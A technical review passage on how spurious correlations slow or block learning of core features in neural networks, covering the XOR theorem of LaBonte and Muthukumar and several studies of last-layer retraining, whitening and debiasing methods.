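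Two harder tasks test what poor selection does to the final network. One uses staircases of 10 and 14 steps with 60,000 examples at $p=0.9$. The other is a Dominoes task with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the spurious one, at $p=0.95$. The table gives the core correlation of the final network.

| Training | Hard staircase | Hard Dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data from the start | 0.76 | 0.70 |
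| ERM on the biased data | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Four debiasing methods, range | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |

All of the methods did worse than the ERM network they were supposed to improve, and on both tasks at least one made the core correlation negative. Even when the researchers upsampled the best selection from any stopping point, worst-group accuracy was only 42% on the staircase and 53% on Dominoes.

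The same methods also selected poorly on the real datasets, including CivilComments, but the cause there is less clear. Qiu and colleagues note that the labels in these datasets are sometimes ambiguous even to people, and that core and spurious features share the same words, so the comparison with two separate sets of bits does not hold.

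## Can a spurious feature stop the core feature from being learned?

The calculation behind the factor $4p(1-p)$ assumes a network has already learned the spurious feature and still has neurons free to learn the core one. It does not show how ordinary training reaches that state, or whether any free neurons remain. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a two-layer ReLU network through a whole training run from random starting weights, with both layers learning at once. For one simple pair of features and a very strong correlation, they prove that the network ends up right on nearly all majority examples and wrong on nearly all minority examples. The run is about as long as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

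### One spurious bit and two core bits

The input is a string of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1. The first two bits are random and determine the label through XOR, and the third is the spurious feature:

$$y=-x_1x_2,\qquad x_3=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y&\text{with probability }p,\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p.\end{cases}$$

The other $d-3$ bits are random and irrelevant. At $p=0.5$ the third bit is irrelevant too, and the task is plain XOR.

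The model is the usual two-layer ReLU network, except that its output is the average over the $m$ neurons instead of the sum. Each weight vector $w_j$ starts in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and each last-layer weight $a_j$ starts at $\theta$ or $-\theta$. Gradient descent uses a fresh batch of examples at every step and minimizes twice the usual logistic loss.

Four neurons are enough to compute the label exactly:

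$$y=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(x_1-x_2)+\sigma(x_2-x_1)-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(-x_1-x_2)\big].$$

A neuron with a positive last-layer weight should therefore point along $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ in its first two coordinates, and a neuron with a negative last-layer weight should point along $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. A neuron's core weight $w_c$ is the length of its component along these directions, and its spurious weight $w_s$ is the size of its third coordinate.

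### Learning XOR without the spurious bit

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) provides the benchmark for the training budget. It studies the same kind of network on plain XOR and proves that about $d$ times some power of $\log d$ examples bring the population loss close to zero when $d$ is large. The number of gradient steps is of order $\log d$ divided by the learning rate. A network in the neural tangent kernel regime needs on the order of $d^2$ examples.

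The logarithm comes from how slowly a neuron finds the core direction. Take a neuron with a positive last-layer weight. Inputs that begin with $(1,-1)$ and inputs that begin with $(-1,1)$ both have the label +1, and they push the neuron's first two weights in exactly opposite directions. If the neuron is active on both, the pushes cancel. They leave a net push only when the neuron is active on one and inactive on the other, which happens when its response to the first two bits outweighs its response to all the others. With time $t$ again equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the core weight follows

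$$\frac{dw_c}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\,|a|\;P\big(|\text{response to the other bits}|\le\sqrt2\,w_c\big)\approx 0.4\,w_c.$$

The approximation holds while $w_c$ is a small part of the weight vector and $|a|$ is about equal to the vector's length, as it is at the start. A random vector of length $\theta$ has a core weight of about $\theta/\sqrt d$. At a growth rate of 0.4, the core weight takes about $1.25\ln d$ time units to reach $\theta$, which is 5.8 for 100 input bits and 17 for a million.

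After this search, the neurons aligned with the core direction outgrow the rest, because a larger weight in either layer increases the gradient of the weight in the other. In Glasgow's proof, it is enough for each of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to have a tenth of the neurons, and training then evens out the combinations' margins.

### The theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar let $d$ grow and tie the other quantities to it. The width lies between $(\log d)^5$ and a power of $d$. The learning rate $\eta$ is well below $(\log d)^{-3}$, and the starting scale $\theta$ is below a certain power of $1/\log d$. Every batch contains far more than $d(\log d)^6/\theta^2$ examples. The condition that matters most is on the minority share:

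$$1-p\ll\frac{1}{\log d}.$$

With probability close to 1, the trained network then has majority accuracy of at least $1-d^{-C}$ and minority accuracy of at most $d^{-C}$, where $C$ is a constant. The network follows the third bit on almost every input, so its minority accuracy is near zero, which is worse than guessing.

The number of steps depends on the starting scale $\theta$. If $\theta$ is a power of $1/\log d$, as in Glasgow's result, training takes about $\log d/(\eta\log\log d)$ steps, and the total number of examples is again $d$ times a power of $\log d$. If $\theta$ is a power of $1/d$, training takes about $\log d/\eta$ steps, the same order as in Glasgow's result, and the batches have to be larger by a power of $d$.

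The two budgets match only in their order of growth. In the first case the run is shorter than hers by a factor of $\log\log d$. At a growth rate of 0.4, a network trained on plain XOR would not have finished by then either, if $d$ is large enough. The proof gives a stronger reason to believe that the spurious feature is what prevents learning, because it shows that the feature reduces the growth rate.

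### From random weights to full reliance on the spurious bit

While the network's output is close to zero, every example has about the same loss derivative. The spurious weight then grows according to

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt}=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,|a|,$$

apart from a small correction. The third bit agrees with the label more often than not, so the pushes do not cancel in pairs, and the neuron is active on half of the examples. The factor is half of the $2p-1$ that appeared in the linear, cubic and parity models. Unlike the push on the core weight, this push does not depend on how far the neuron already points in the right direction.

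The push always moves the third coordinate toward the sign of $a$. If the coordinate starts with the opposite sign, it shrinks to zero, changes sign and grows again. This alignment is fast, taking on the order of $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ time units. For example, with 100 input bits and $p=0.9$, a typical spurious weight of $0.1\,\theta$ shrinks at a rate of $0.4\,\theta$ and reaches zero after 0.25 time units, or five steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

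Once the signs agree, the spurious weight and the last-layer weight amplify each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare the change per step in the two weights:

$$\Delta w_s\asymp\eta\,(w_s+\theta),\qquad \Delta w_c\lesssim\eta\,w_c+\eta\,\theta\,\frac{(\log d)^C}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor, and $\lesssim$ means at most, up to a constant factor. Both weights can grow exponentially, at rates that differ only by a constant. But the spurious weight has a head start, because from the first step on its update also includes a term of size $\eta\theta$, while the corresponding term for the core weight is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

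If the rest of the neuron stays the same, the spurious weight grows as $\theta\sinh\big((p-\frac12)t\big)$. At $p=0.9$ it matches the length of the starting vector after 2.2 time units in any dimension $d$, while the core weight takes $1.25\ln d$. The spurious weight grows more slowly when the correlation is weaker. At $p=0.6$ it takes 8.8 time units, so it reaches that length before the core weight only if there are more than about 1,100 input bits. At $p=0.55$ this requires more than a million. These estimates are rough because the rate of 0.4 changes as the core weight catches up with the rest of the neuron.

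After a time of order $\log\log d$, every neuron's spurious weight is much larger in magnitude than all its other components. A neuron with a positive last-layer weight is then active when $x_3=1$, and one with a negative last-layer weight when $x_3=-1$, so the output has the sign of $x_3$ on almost all inputs. This part of the proof holds for any fixed agreement rate above one half, not only when the minority share vanishes, so with enough input bits the network always goes through an early stage of relying on the spurious bit alone.

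Just Train Twice depends on such a stage. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method's first network has to train at least this long before its mistakes are informative.

### How large margins shut off the core gradient

From here on, the margins are close to $+\gamma$ for the majority group and $-\gamma$ for the minority group, where $\gamma$ is of the order of $w_s^2$. Let $\psi(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss derivative is proportional to $1-\psi(\gamma)$ for a majority example and to $\psi(\gamma)$ for a minority example. The two groups push the spurious weight in opposite directions, with a net effect of

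$$p\,\big(1-\psi(\gamma)\big)-(1-p)\,\psi(\gamma)=p-\psi(\gamma),$$

and the spurious weight changes by about $\eta\,w_s\,(p-\psi(\gamma))$ per step. While $\gamma$ is small, $\psi(\gamma)$ is about one half and growth is exponential. When $\gamma$ is large and almost all examples belong to the majority, the rate falls to about $e^{-\gamma}$. Integrating the equation for $p$ close to 1 shows how sharply this slows training. The margin needs 1.9 time units to grow from 1 to 2, 2.7 to grow from 2 to 3, 5.0 from 3 to 4, and 10.4 from 4 to 5.

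The core weight suffers more than this slowdown suggests, since the spurious bit now decides by itself whether a neuron is active. Inputs that begin with $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and share the same third bit activate the same neurons, so their pushes cancel. The cancellation would be perfect if the two inputs had equal loss derivatives. They differ only to the extent that the network's margins on them differ, which depends on the core weights it already has. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at large margins of either sign, so even a difference in margins hardly changes the derivatives. The resulting bound is

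$$\Delta w_c\lesssim\eta\,e^{-\gamma}\,w_s^2\,w_c+\frac{\eta\,\theta}{\sqrt d\,\log d},$$

where $w_s$ is the largest spurious weight of any neuron.

In the theorem's regime, the minority examples do not teach the network the core feature, even though it gets them badly wrong. Their loss derivatives are close to the maximum, but this is true of both members of a pair, so their gradient contributions also cancel. A minority example can teach the core feature only to a neuron whose activity still depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no such neuron is left. The factor $4p(1-p)$, in contrast, describes neurons whose activity the spurious feature does not yet determine.

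When $\gamma$ is large, each additional unit of margin takes about $e^{\gamma}/(2\gamma)$ time units, during which the core weight grows at a relative rate of at most a constant times $\gamma e^{-\gamma}$. The product of the two is constant, so each unit of margin multiplies the core weight by at most a fixed factor. Training ends when $\gamma$ is about $\log\log d$, so the core weight grows by at most a power of $\log d$, short of the factor of $\sqrt d$ it needed.

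The same reasoning suggests that, with no minority group, the core weight would need a margin proportional to $\log d$ to grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and reaching that margin would take a time that grows as a power of $d$. The theorem does not cover runs this long, but nothing in the recurrences suggests that a longer run would help.

### Why the minority share has to vanish

The condition on the minority share keeps the spurious weight growing until the end of the run. When $\gamma=\log\log d$, $1-\psi(\gamma)$ is about $1/\log d$. If the minority share were larger than this, $p-\psi(\gamma)$ would become negative before the run ended. The spurious weight would stop growing at the margin where $\psi(\gamma)=p$. This margin is the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the two-sign example.

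The theorem therefore covers training only until some point before the spurious weight reaches its resting value, and it does not rule out the core feature emerging later. Suppose the minority share is $1/(\log d)^2$, which satisfies the condition. If LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for a single neuron, derived below for a fixed minority share, is extended to this case, the core feature takes over at about $(\ln d)^3/(8\ln\ln d)$ time units. Training would still have used only $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples by then. For such a minority share, the theorem would show that learning the core feature takes more than $d$ times a particular power of $\log d$ examples, but not that it never happens.

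The theorem also does not specify how far below the threshold $1/\ln d$ the minority share must be to count as "vanishing" in a given dataset. The threshold is 0.22 for 100 input bits and still 0.07 for a million. In a simulation illustrating the phases, with $d=100$ and a minority share of 10%, the spurious weight dominates and the core weights stay small, even though the share is only about half the threshold.

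### A minority group of fixed size

For a constant minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar present simulations and an idealized calculation as preliminary evidence. Their simulations use 100 input bits, 10 neurons, a learning rate of 0.05, a starting scale of 0.01 and batches of 5,000 examples. With a large enough minority share, several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500. The spurious weights grew exponentially at first, then shrank but did not disappear. Neurons with large core weights had small spurious weights and vice versa, and more neurons specialized in the core feature as the minority share increased.

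In related runs with 50 neurons, the researchers tracked the average margin of each group. With a small minority share, the two margins were nearly equal and opposite, as in the theorem. With a larger share, the minority margin recovered, and eventually the network classified both groups perfectly.

Their explanation is that the spurious weight overshoots its resting value and then shrinks, which weakens the suppression of the core feature and lets it grow. The growth equation does not support this. The rate $p-\psi(\gamma)$ falls to zero as the margin approaches its resting value, so small steps cannot take the weight past its own resting value. Their own lemma shows that the spurious weight steadily approaches that value when the core weight is zero. A weight above the resting value would also not shrink fast, since $p-\psi(\gamma)$ is never below $-(1-p)$.

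The spurious weight more likely shrinks because the core weight grows. A growing core weight raises the margins of both groups, which lowers the loss derivative per example by about the same amount in each. Because the majority group is larger, its push in favor of the spurious weight weakens more than the minority's push against it, which shifts the net effect toward shrinking that weight. The researchers calculate this effect in an appendix, for the idealized neuron described next. If this is the main cause, learning the core feature makes the network reduce its spurious weight, and not the reverse.

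### When one neuron's core weight overtakes its spurious weight

The idealized calculation follows a single neuron that has both weights. Its last-layer weight is equal in size to $w_s$, and the margins of the two groups are

$$\gamma_{maj}=w_s(w_s+w_c),\qquad \gamma_{min}=w_s(w_c-w_s).$$

The core weight grows according to

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt}=w_s^2\,\big[\,p\,\psi(-\gamma_{maj})+(1-p)\,\psi(-\gamma_{min})\big]\,w_c.$$

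The spurious weight follows a similar equation, in which the two terms in brackets have opposite signs.

Suppose that the spurious weight has reached its resting value, $\sqrt{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$, and that the core weight is still too small to affect the margins. The majority term is then $p(1-p)$ and the minority term is $(1-p)p$, so the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R=2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

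It equals the spurious weight after the time

$$t^*=\frac1R\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}}{w_c(0)}.$$

The table gives this crossing time for a starting core weight of 0.01, and the equivalent number of steps at the simulations' learning rate.

| Minority share | Resting spurious weight | Core growth rate $R$ | Crossing time | Steps at learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.40 | 12.6 | about 250 |
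| 1% | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 | about 8,100 |

The formula ignores the core weight's effect on the margins, which becomes noticeable only shortly before the crossing. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, including this effect would shift the crossing by an amount that does not depend on the starting core weight. The formula also measures time only from when the spurious weight levels off. At a minority share of 10%, the spurious weight takes roughly 12.5 time units to grow to that point from 0.01, which brings the total to about 25 time units, or 500 steps.

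This is close to when core weights took off in the simulations, but the agreement is partly coincidental. With a starting scale of 0.01 and 100 input bits, a typical core weight starts at about 0.001 instead of 0.01, which raises the total to about 620 steps. The lemma still gives the right order of magnitude for the delay. It also suggests that the 10% run that illustrates the suppression would have learned the core feature if training had continued long enough.

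The idealization places both features in one neuron, while the simulated neurons specialized. This matters because the growth rate of the core weight includes the factor $w_s^2$, so a neuron without a spurious weight would never learn the core feature. As a result, $R$ is largest at a minority share of about 17% and falls to zero as the groups become balanced. The formula gives a crossing time of 21 at a minority share of 40%, longer than the 12.6 at 10%. Real networks instead learn XOR fastest when the third bit is uninformative.

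The equation for the core weight is also not derived from the network. It treats the upper bound from the proof as an equality and adds a term for the minority group, whose pushes cancel in neurons that the spurious bit controls. For a neuron with no spurious weight, we can instead multiply the plain XOR rate of 0.4 by the slowdown factor $4p(1-p)$. This gives 0.14 at a minority share of 10% and 0.016 at 1%, compared with 0.40 and 0.091 in the table, and the rate is highest on balanced data. In both estimates, the wait grows roughly in inverse proportion to the minority share, but the individual crossing times in the table could easily be off several-fold.

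A long but finite delay also reconciles the theorem with the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, in which networks eventually fitted the core parity at $p=0.99$. Those networks had a fixed number of input bits and no limit on training time, whereas in the theorem the minority share vanishes as the number of input bits grows, and training stops early. The two results would conflict only if the theorem held for a fixed minority share and any length of training.

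### Is the core feature still in the representation?

LaBonte and Muthukumar measure the accuracy of the network's own output and do not analyze a refitted last layer. The core feature could still be decodable even though the core weights are small. The theorem allows widths up to any power of $d$, so its networks may be wide enough for their random starting weights to make XOR decodable.

A different part of their proof does imply that this feature is lost during the run. When the spurious weight of every neuron dominates, $x_3$ alone determines, on almost all inputs, which neurons are active. An active neuron's output is linear in the input, so any new last layer computes one linear function of the bits for inputs with $x_3=1$ and another for inputs with $x_3=-1$. Neither can reproduce XOR, because with the other bits held fixed, a linear function, even with a constant added, gets at most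 three of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ right. Accuracy on balanced data therefore cannot exceed about 75%, however wide the network is. Fitting the new layer with the logistic loss is unlikely to reach even that, because on balanced data the label is uncorrelated with each individual bit.

In this regime, then, the features themselves are faulty, not just the last layer's weighting of them. The argument applies at the end of training in the theorem's setting, where the minority share is vanishing. It does not apply to the simulations in which some neurons specialized in the core feature, because the activity of those neurons still depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

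### How far the result extends

The proof covers two-layer networks with one core and one spurious feature, trained on new examples in every batch. It does not cover training that reuses examples, where a network could memorize the minority examples instead of learning XOR from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar say they formally prove Qiu and colleagues' finding that easier spurious features delay the core feature more, but the theorem only compares a one-bit spurious feature with no spurious feature, so it does not vary the feature's difficulty.

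The restriction to inputs of +1 and −1 also matters because it keeps every input at a fixed distance from the boundary between the classes, while normally distributed inputs can be arbitrarily close to it. Glasgow could not extend the later part of her proof to normally distributed inputs, because the core weights might then grow in the wrong direction when the margins of the four combinations become very unequal. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) studies plain XOR with such inputs and notes that Glasgow's analysis relies critically on a positive margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof builds on hers and also holds only for Boolean data.

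## What does retraining the last layer change inside these models?

A new last layer can only reweight what the hidden units already compute, so it helps most when some units compute the core feature and others compute the spurious one. Neurons specialized this way in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found the same split in networks trained on their parity and staircase data, and also looked for it in image networks.

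### Two groups of neurons

In training at an agreement rate of 90%, some neurons' weights on the spurious bits rose sharply early on, and almost all of these neurons stayed focused on those bits until the end. The neurons that later learned the core bits were those whose spurious weights had not risen early. In a four-layer network, core neurons took input mainly from core neurons in the layer below, and spurious neurons from spurious ones.

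A spurious neuron stays spurious because the gradient contributions to its core weights cancel, as in the XOR model. For parities, they cancel when the spurious bits alone determine whether the neuron is active and the rest of the network gives every example the same core margin.

Qiu and colleagues prove this under the condition that the neuron's core weights sum to less than each of its spurious weights. This condition is not quite enough, because two equal spurious weights can cancel, so that the core bits determine the result. The core weights must sum to less than the smallest total, in absolute value, that the spurious weights can produce. Where this holds, the spurious neurons cannot learn the core feature, and a small network may have too few other neurons to learn it.

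No input coordinate of an image is marked as core or spurious, so the researchers used the last layer of image networks as a probe. They fitted it once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious feature. For each fit, they counted the hidden units whose weights passed a threshold. They then removed the units that passed in both fits and again measured the correlation between prediction and feature.

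| Dataset | Units used for core | Units used for spurious | Used for both | Core correlation before and after removal | Spurious correlation before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.80, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.58, 0.54 |

The overlap is small, but chance would produce about as much. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units before its last layer, and random sets of these sizes would share about 5 units on Waterbirds, 3 on Dominoes and 10 on CelebA. The fits also don't show what the units respond to, only which ones a classifier uses. A unit that responds to both the bird and the background could get a large weight in only one classifier. The image results are weaker evidence for two separate groups than the plots of individual neurons, which show the weights on each bit.

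### Why the spurious group keeps its influence

Suppose that the network does consist of two groups, and that its output is $\gamma_c f_c(x)+\gamma_s f_s(x)$. The core margin $\gamma_c$ and the spurious margin $\gamma_s$ add up on majority examples and work against each other on minority examples. With $\psi$ again the sigmoid, the average loss is

$$L=-p\,\ln\psi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-p)\,\ln\psi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

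Qiu and colleagues fix $\gamma_c$ and look for the $\gamma_s$ that minimizes this loss. At $\gamma_s=0$, the slope of the loss is $-(2p-1)\,\psi(-\gamma_c)$. This is negative for any finite $\gamma_c$ if $p$ is above one half, so some reliance on the spurious feature always lowers the loss. This is true even though the core feature is never wrong here and the spurious feature adds no information. Extra confidence on nine majority examples lowers the loss more than the lost confidence on one minority example raises it.

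Setting the slope to zero gives $p\,\psi(-\gamma_c-\gamma_s)=(1-p)\,\psi(-\gamma_c+\gamma_s)$, a quadratic equation in $e^{\gamma_s}$ whose positive solution is

$$e^{\gamma_s}=\frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)\,e^{2\gamma_c}}}{2(1-p)\,e^{\gamma_c}}.$$

On balanced data the right-hand side is 1, so the best spurious margin is zero for any core margin. The table gives the results for $p=0.9$. Its last column is the gradient the core feature receives, relative to balanced data.

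| Core margin | Best spurious margin | Resulting minority margin | Best spurious margin on balanced data | Relative core gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 3.89 | 0 | 0.60 |

The first row contains the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the slowdown factor $4p(1-p)$ from the parity analysis. As the core margin grows without limit, the best spurious margin in the equation approaches $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 here, although Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero. The spurious weight leveled off at the same value in Nagarajan and colleagues' statistical skew, because the logistic loss is almost exponential at large margins. The relative core gradient rises to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p=0.99$, the core feature grows 25 times more slowly than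 on balanced data at first, but only 5 times more slowly later.

The minority margin turns positive once the core margin exceeds $\frac12\ln\frac{3p-1}{1-p}$, which is 1.42 at $p=0.9$ and 2.64 at $p=0.99$. Removing the spurious margin corrects wrong predictions only below this threshold, because above it the network already classifies the minority group correctly and a refit just evens out its confidence. This fits the observation that retraining the last layer helped most early in training.

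It also fits the observation that a small amount of balanced data brings most of the benefit. At a core margin of 2, the best spurious margin is 2.92 if 99% of the examples agree, 1.28 at 90% and 0 at 50%. Lowering agreement from 99% to 90% is enough to make the minority margin positive.

In the parity experiments, the spurious feature stayed decodable after long training when the agreement rate was high, even with a penalty on large weights. When the rate was about 60%, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core feature. The calculation explains only part of this. It gives a much smaller spurious margin at 60%, falling from 0.41 to 0.20, but the margin halves at any agreement rate, and halving it does not erase the feature.

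### The last-layer weights before and after

Qiu and colleagues then measured the average last-layer weight of each group of neurons, before and after refitting. They fitted one new last layer on balanced data and another on the original distribution, where $p$ was still 90%.

| Task | Last layer | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
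| Parity | Refitted on the original distribution | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity | Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | Original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase | Refitted on the original distribution | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase | Refitted on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

Balanced data reduced the spurious weights almost to zero, as the calculation predicts. The ratios of 57 and 17 are rough because their denominator is 0.01 after rounding. For parities, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to more than 100.

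Retraining the last layer cannot add features that the core neurons have not learned. On the two hard tasks where the debiasing methods failed, refitting the ERM network's last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation to 0.62 for staircases and 0.55 for Dominoes. Compared with a network trained on balanced data from the start, this closed about a third of the gap for staircases and half of it for Dominoes.

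### Why would unbalanced data help?

The calculation gives no reason for the spurious weights to shrink when the data keep their correlation, yet for parities the ratio more than doubled. LaBonte, Muthukumar and a colleague had earlier found a similar gain on image and text benchmarks and called it a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues tested and rejected another explanation before tracing that gain to group balance.

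Their first hypothesis combined two known effects. One is neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training examples converge toward the class mean late in training. The majority group dominates that mean, so the last layer would learn to separate the majority groups. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so their representations would still differ between groups. The second effect is the implicit bias of gradient descent toward the max-margin predictor, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

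To test the first part, they tracked the spread within classes relative to the spread between $K$ classes,

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{within}\,\Sigma_{between}^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Neural collapse means that this number goes to zero. It did not do so on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, where negation words are the spurious feature), even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

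This test may not have measured the right layer. The representation had 100,352 numbers per image, which is 2,048 channels at 49 positions, so the test seems to have used the feature maps from before the network averages them over positions. The last layer receives only the averages, which could collapse even if the maps do not.

The results did not support the second part of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer still had not converged to the max-margin predictor. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was also a poor guide to its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

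Hill and colleagues then set the ratio of minority to majority examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the original training and for the refit, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. The refitted networks scored much like networks trained entirely at the held-out ratio. The correlation between the two scores was at least 0.90 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments at every ratio, but on CelebA it was 0.35 at one ratio.

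This result agrees with the models in which both features are present and $p$ sets their weights. The result would not hold if strong correlations had damaged the core feature during training, because a new last layer could not repair the damage. However, all the networks were pretrained, which makes such damage less likely.

Hill and colleagues also found where the earlier gains without group labels came from. On Waterbirds, the refit had used half of the validation set, which has better group balance than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the way the original training balanced the classes had hurt the networks, which left room for the refit to improve them. In one such case on CelebA, a class-balanced refit recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced network, so the original training had damaged the last-layer weights but not the features.

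Automatic Feature Reweighting (2023) upweights held-out examples that the original network gets wrong. It weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\alpha\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and $\alpha$ is a setting. When $p=0.9$, a network that uses only the spurious feature has $\hat p=0.9$ on the majority group and 0.1 on the minority group. With $\alpha=2.75$, each minority example gets about nine times the weight of a majority example, which balances the groups almost exactly.

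### What the penalty changes

Qiu and colleagues report a gain from retraining on training data with a heavy L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Group balance does not explain this gain. Hill and colleagues refitted without a penalty, which likely explains the difference between the two results.

In the two-group model, adding a penalty of $\mu(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)$ to the loss makes the best spurious margin exactly zero at any agreement rate $p$ below 100%. At $\gamma_s=0$, the best core margin satisfies $\psi(-\gamma_c)=\mu$, so increasing $\gamma_s$ would reduce the loss at a rate of $(2p-1)\mu$ but raise the penalty at a rate of $\mu$. Without the penalty, the network can gain confidence from both features at once. With it, the network uses only the core feature, because both margins are penalized equally and the core feature is never wrong.

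The result depends on two properties of the model. The first is that both groups need equally large last-layer weights to produce the same margin. If the core neurons respond less strongly, their margin costs more, and the spurious weight stays at zero only while the core response is at least $2p-1$ times as strong as the spurious one. At $p=0.95$, that means 90%. The second is a core feature without errors. If it is right with probability $q$, the spurious weight is zero only while the penalty keeps the core margin below

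$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the core feature is right 99% of the time and the spurious feature 95% of the time, the limit is 1.65, well below the core feature's log-odds of 4.60. If the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one, any penalty that removes the spurious weight also removes the core weight.

### Whitening before the refit

Holstege and colleagues start from this dependence on response strength. Like a squared penalty on the weights, the max-margin predictor favors directions of the representation with large variance, where spurious features often lie. Whitening the representation removes this preference. Their method uses a single covariance for all the data and needs no domain or group labels, whereas DARE whitens each domain separately.

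Their synthetic example has a core input and a spurious input, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise, and many inputs that are pure noise. The spurious input is multiplied by 5. With $p=0.9$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, logistic regression on 1,000 examples relied heavily on the spurious input and used the noise inputs to memorize the minority group. Holstege and colleagues prove limits for the weights after whitening, as the numbers of noise inputs and examples both grow, with more noise inputs than examples. For these settings, the core weight approaches 0.97, and the spurious weight multiplied by its scale approaches 0.02.

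These limits are the weights linear regression would find with unlimited data. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of a large scale but leaves any advantage from information about the label. If the noise in both features has a standard deviation of 1, the limits become 0.40 and 0.24.

On real data, the researchers fitted logistic regression to the frozen features of the training set, balancing the classes but not the groups. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, averaged over ten training runs. It beat standardization, which rescales each unit separately and keeps the correlations between units, by 23.6 points. The gain was also significant on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

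Better group balance cannot account for the Waterbirds gain, because the minority group made up 5% of both the training set and the validation set used to choose the penalty. Hill and colleagues found that retraining at the same balance brings no improvement, but that finding therefore applies to a refit on the original features, not to one that rescales them first.

Whitening also helped Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets, where the refitted classifiers already relied less on high-variance directions. Whitening assumes that the spurious feature has the large variance. This may not hold for negation words in MultiNLI, which a classifier may also need to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

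### Units that carry both features

The persistence calculation and the factor $4p(1-p)$ both assume that the output is a sum of a spurious part and a core part, each with its own neurons. Chew and Wang tested this in convolutional networks by swapping halves of Dominoes images and measuring how both the hidden units and the prediction changed.

The last convolutional layer produced 512 feature maps, each recording one channel's response at every position in the image. In a network trained with ERM on the correlated data, the core half typically accounted for about half of the effect on a map, but at individual positions its share was usually close to either 0% or 100%. A channel responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, and the network then averaged the map into a single number that mixed the two.

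A refit can still succeed with mixed units, since two different mixtures were enough to cancel the spurious part in the linear network. But it has to balance many mixtures against each other instead of turning down one group of neurons, and a penalty or a small balanced dataset limits how well it can do so.

Chew and Wang tried retraining more than the last layer. With only the last layer retrained, the core half accounted for 81.6% of the effect on the prediction. Adding another fully connected layer after the averaging raised this share to 83.0%, and retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it to 85.7%. Replacing the averaging with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, raised it to 95.2%, nearly the same as in a network trained without the spurious correlation. The frozen convolutional layers had kept the two features separate, but the averaging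 had mixed them.

Qiu and colleagues used a probe and found almost no shared units on Dominoes. This is compatible with the result from swapping halves, because the probe detects which units a classifier needs, while swapping halves detects what each unit responds to. If swapping halves is the right measure for image networks, refitting the last layer should leave some of the spurious influence in place, as Le and colleagues concluded for medical data.

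In Dominoes, the two features always occupy different halves of the image, which gives the attention module an advantage it may not have elsewhere. In text, a single word can carry both the meaning and the spurious cue, and the module then cannot separate them by choosing positions. Chew and Wang report that the module consistently outperformed Deep Feature Reweighting across six benchmark datasets.
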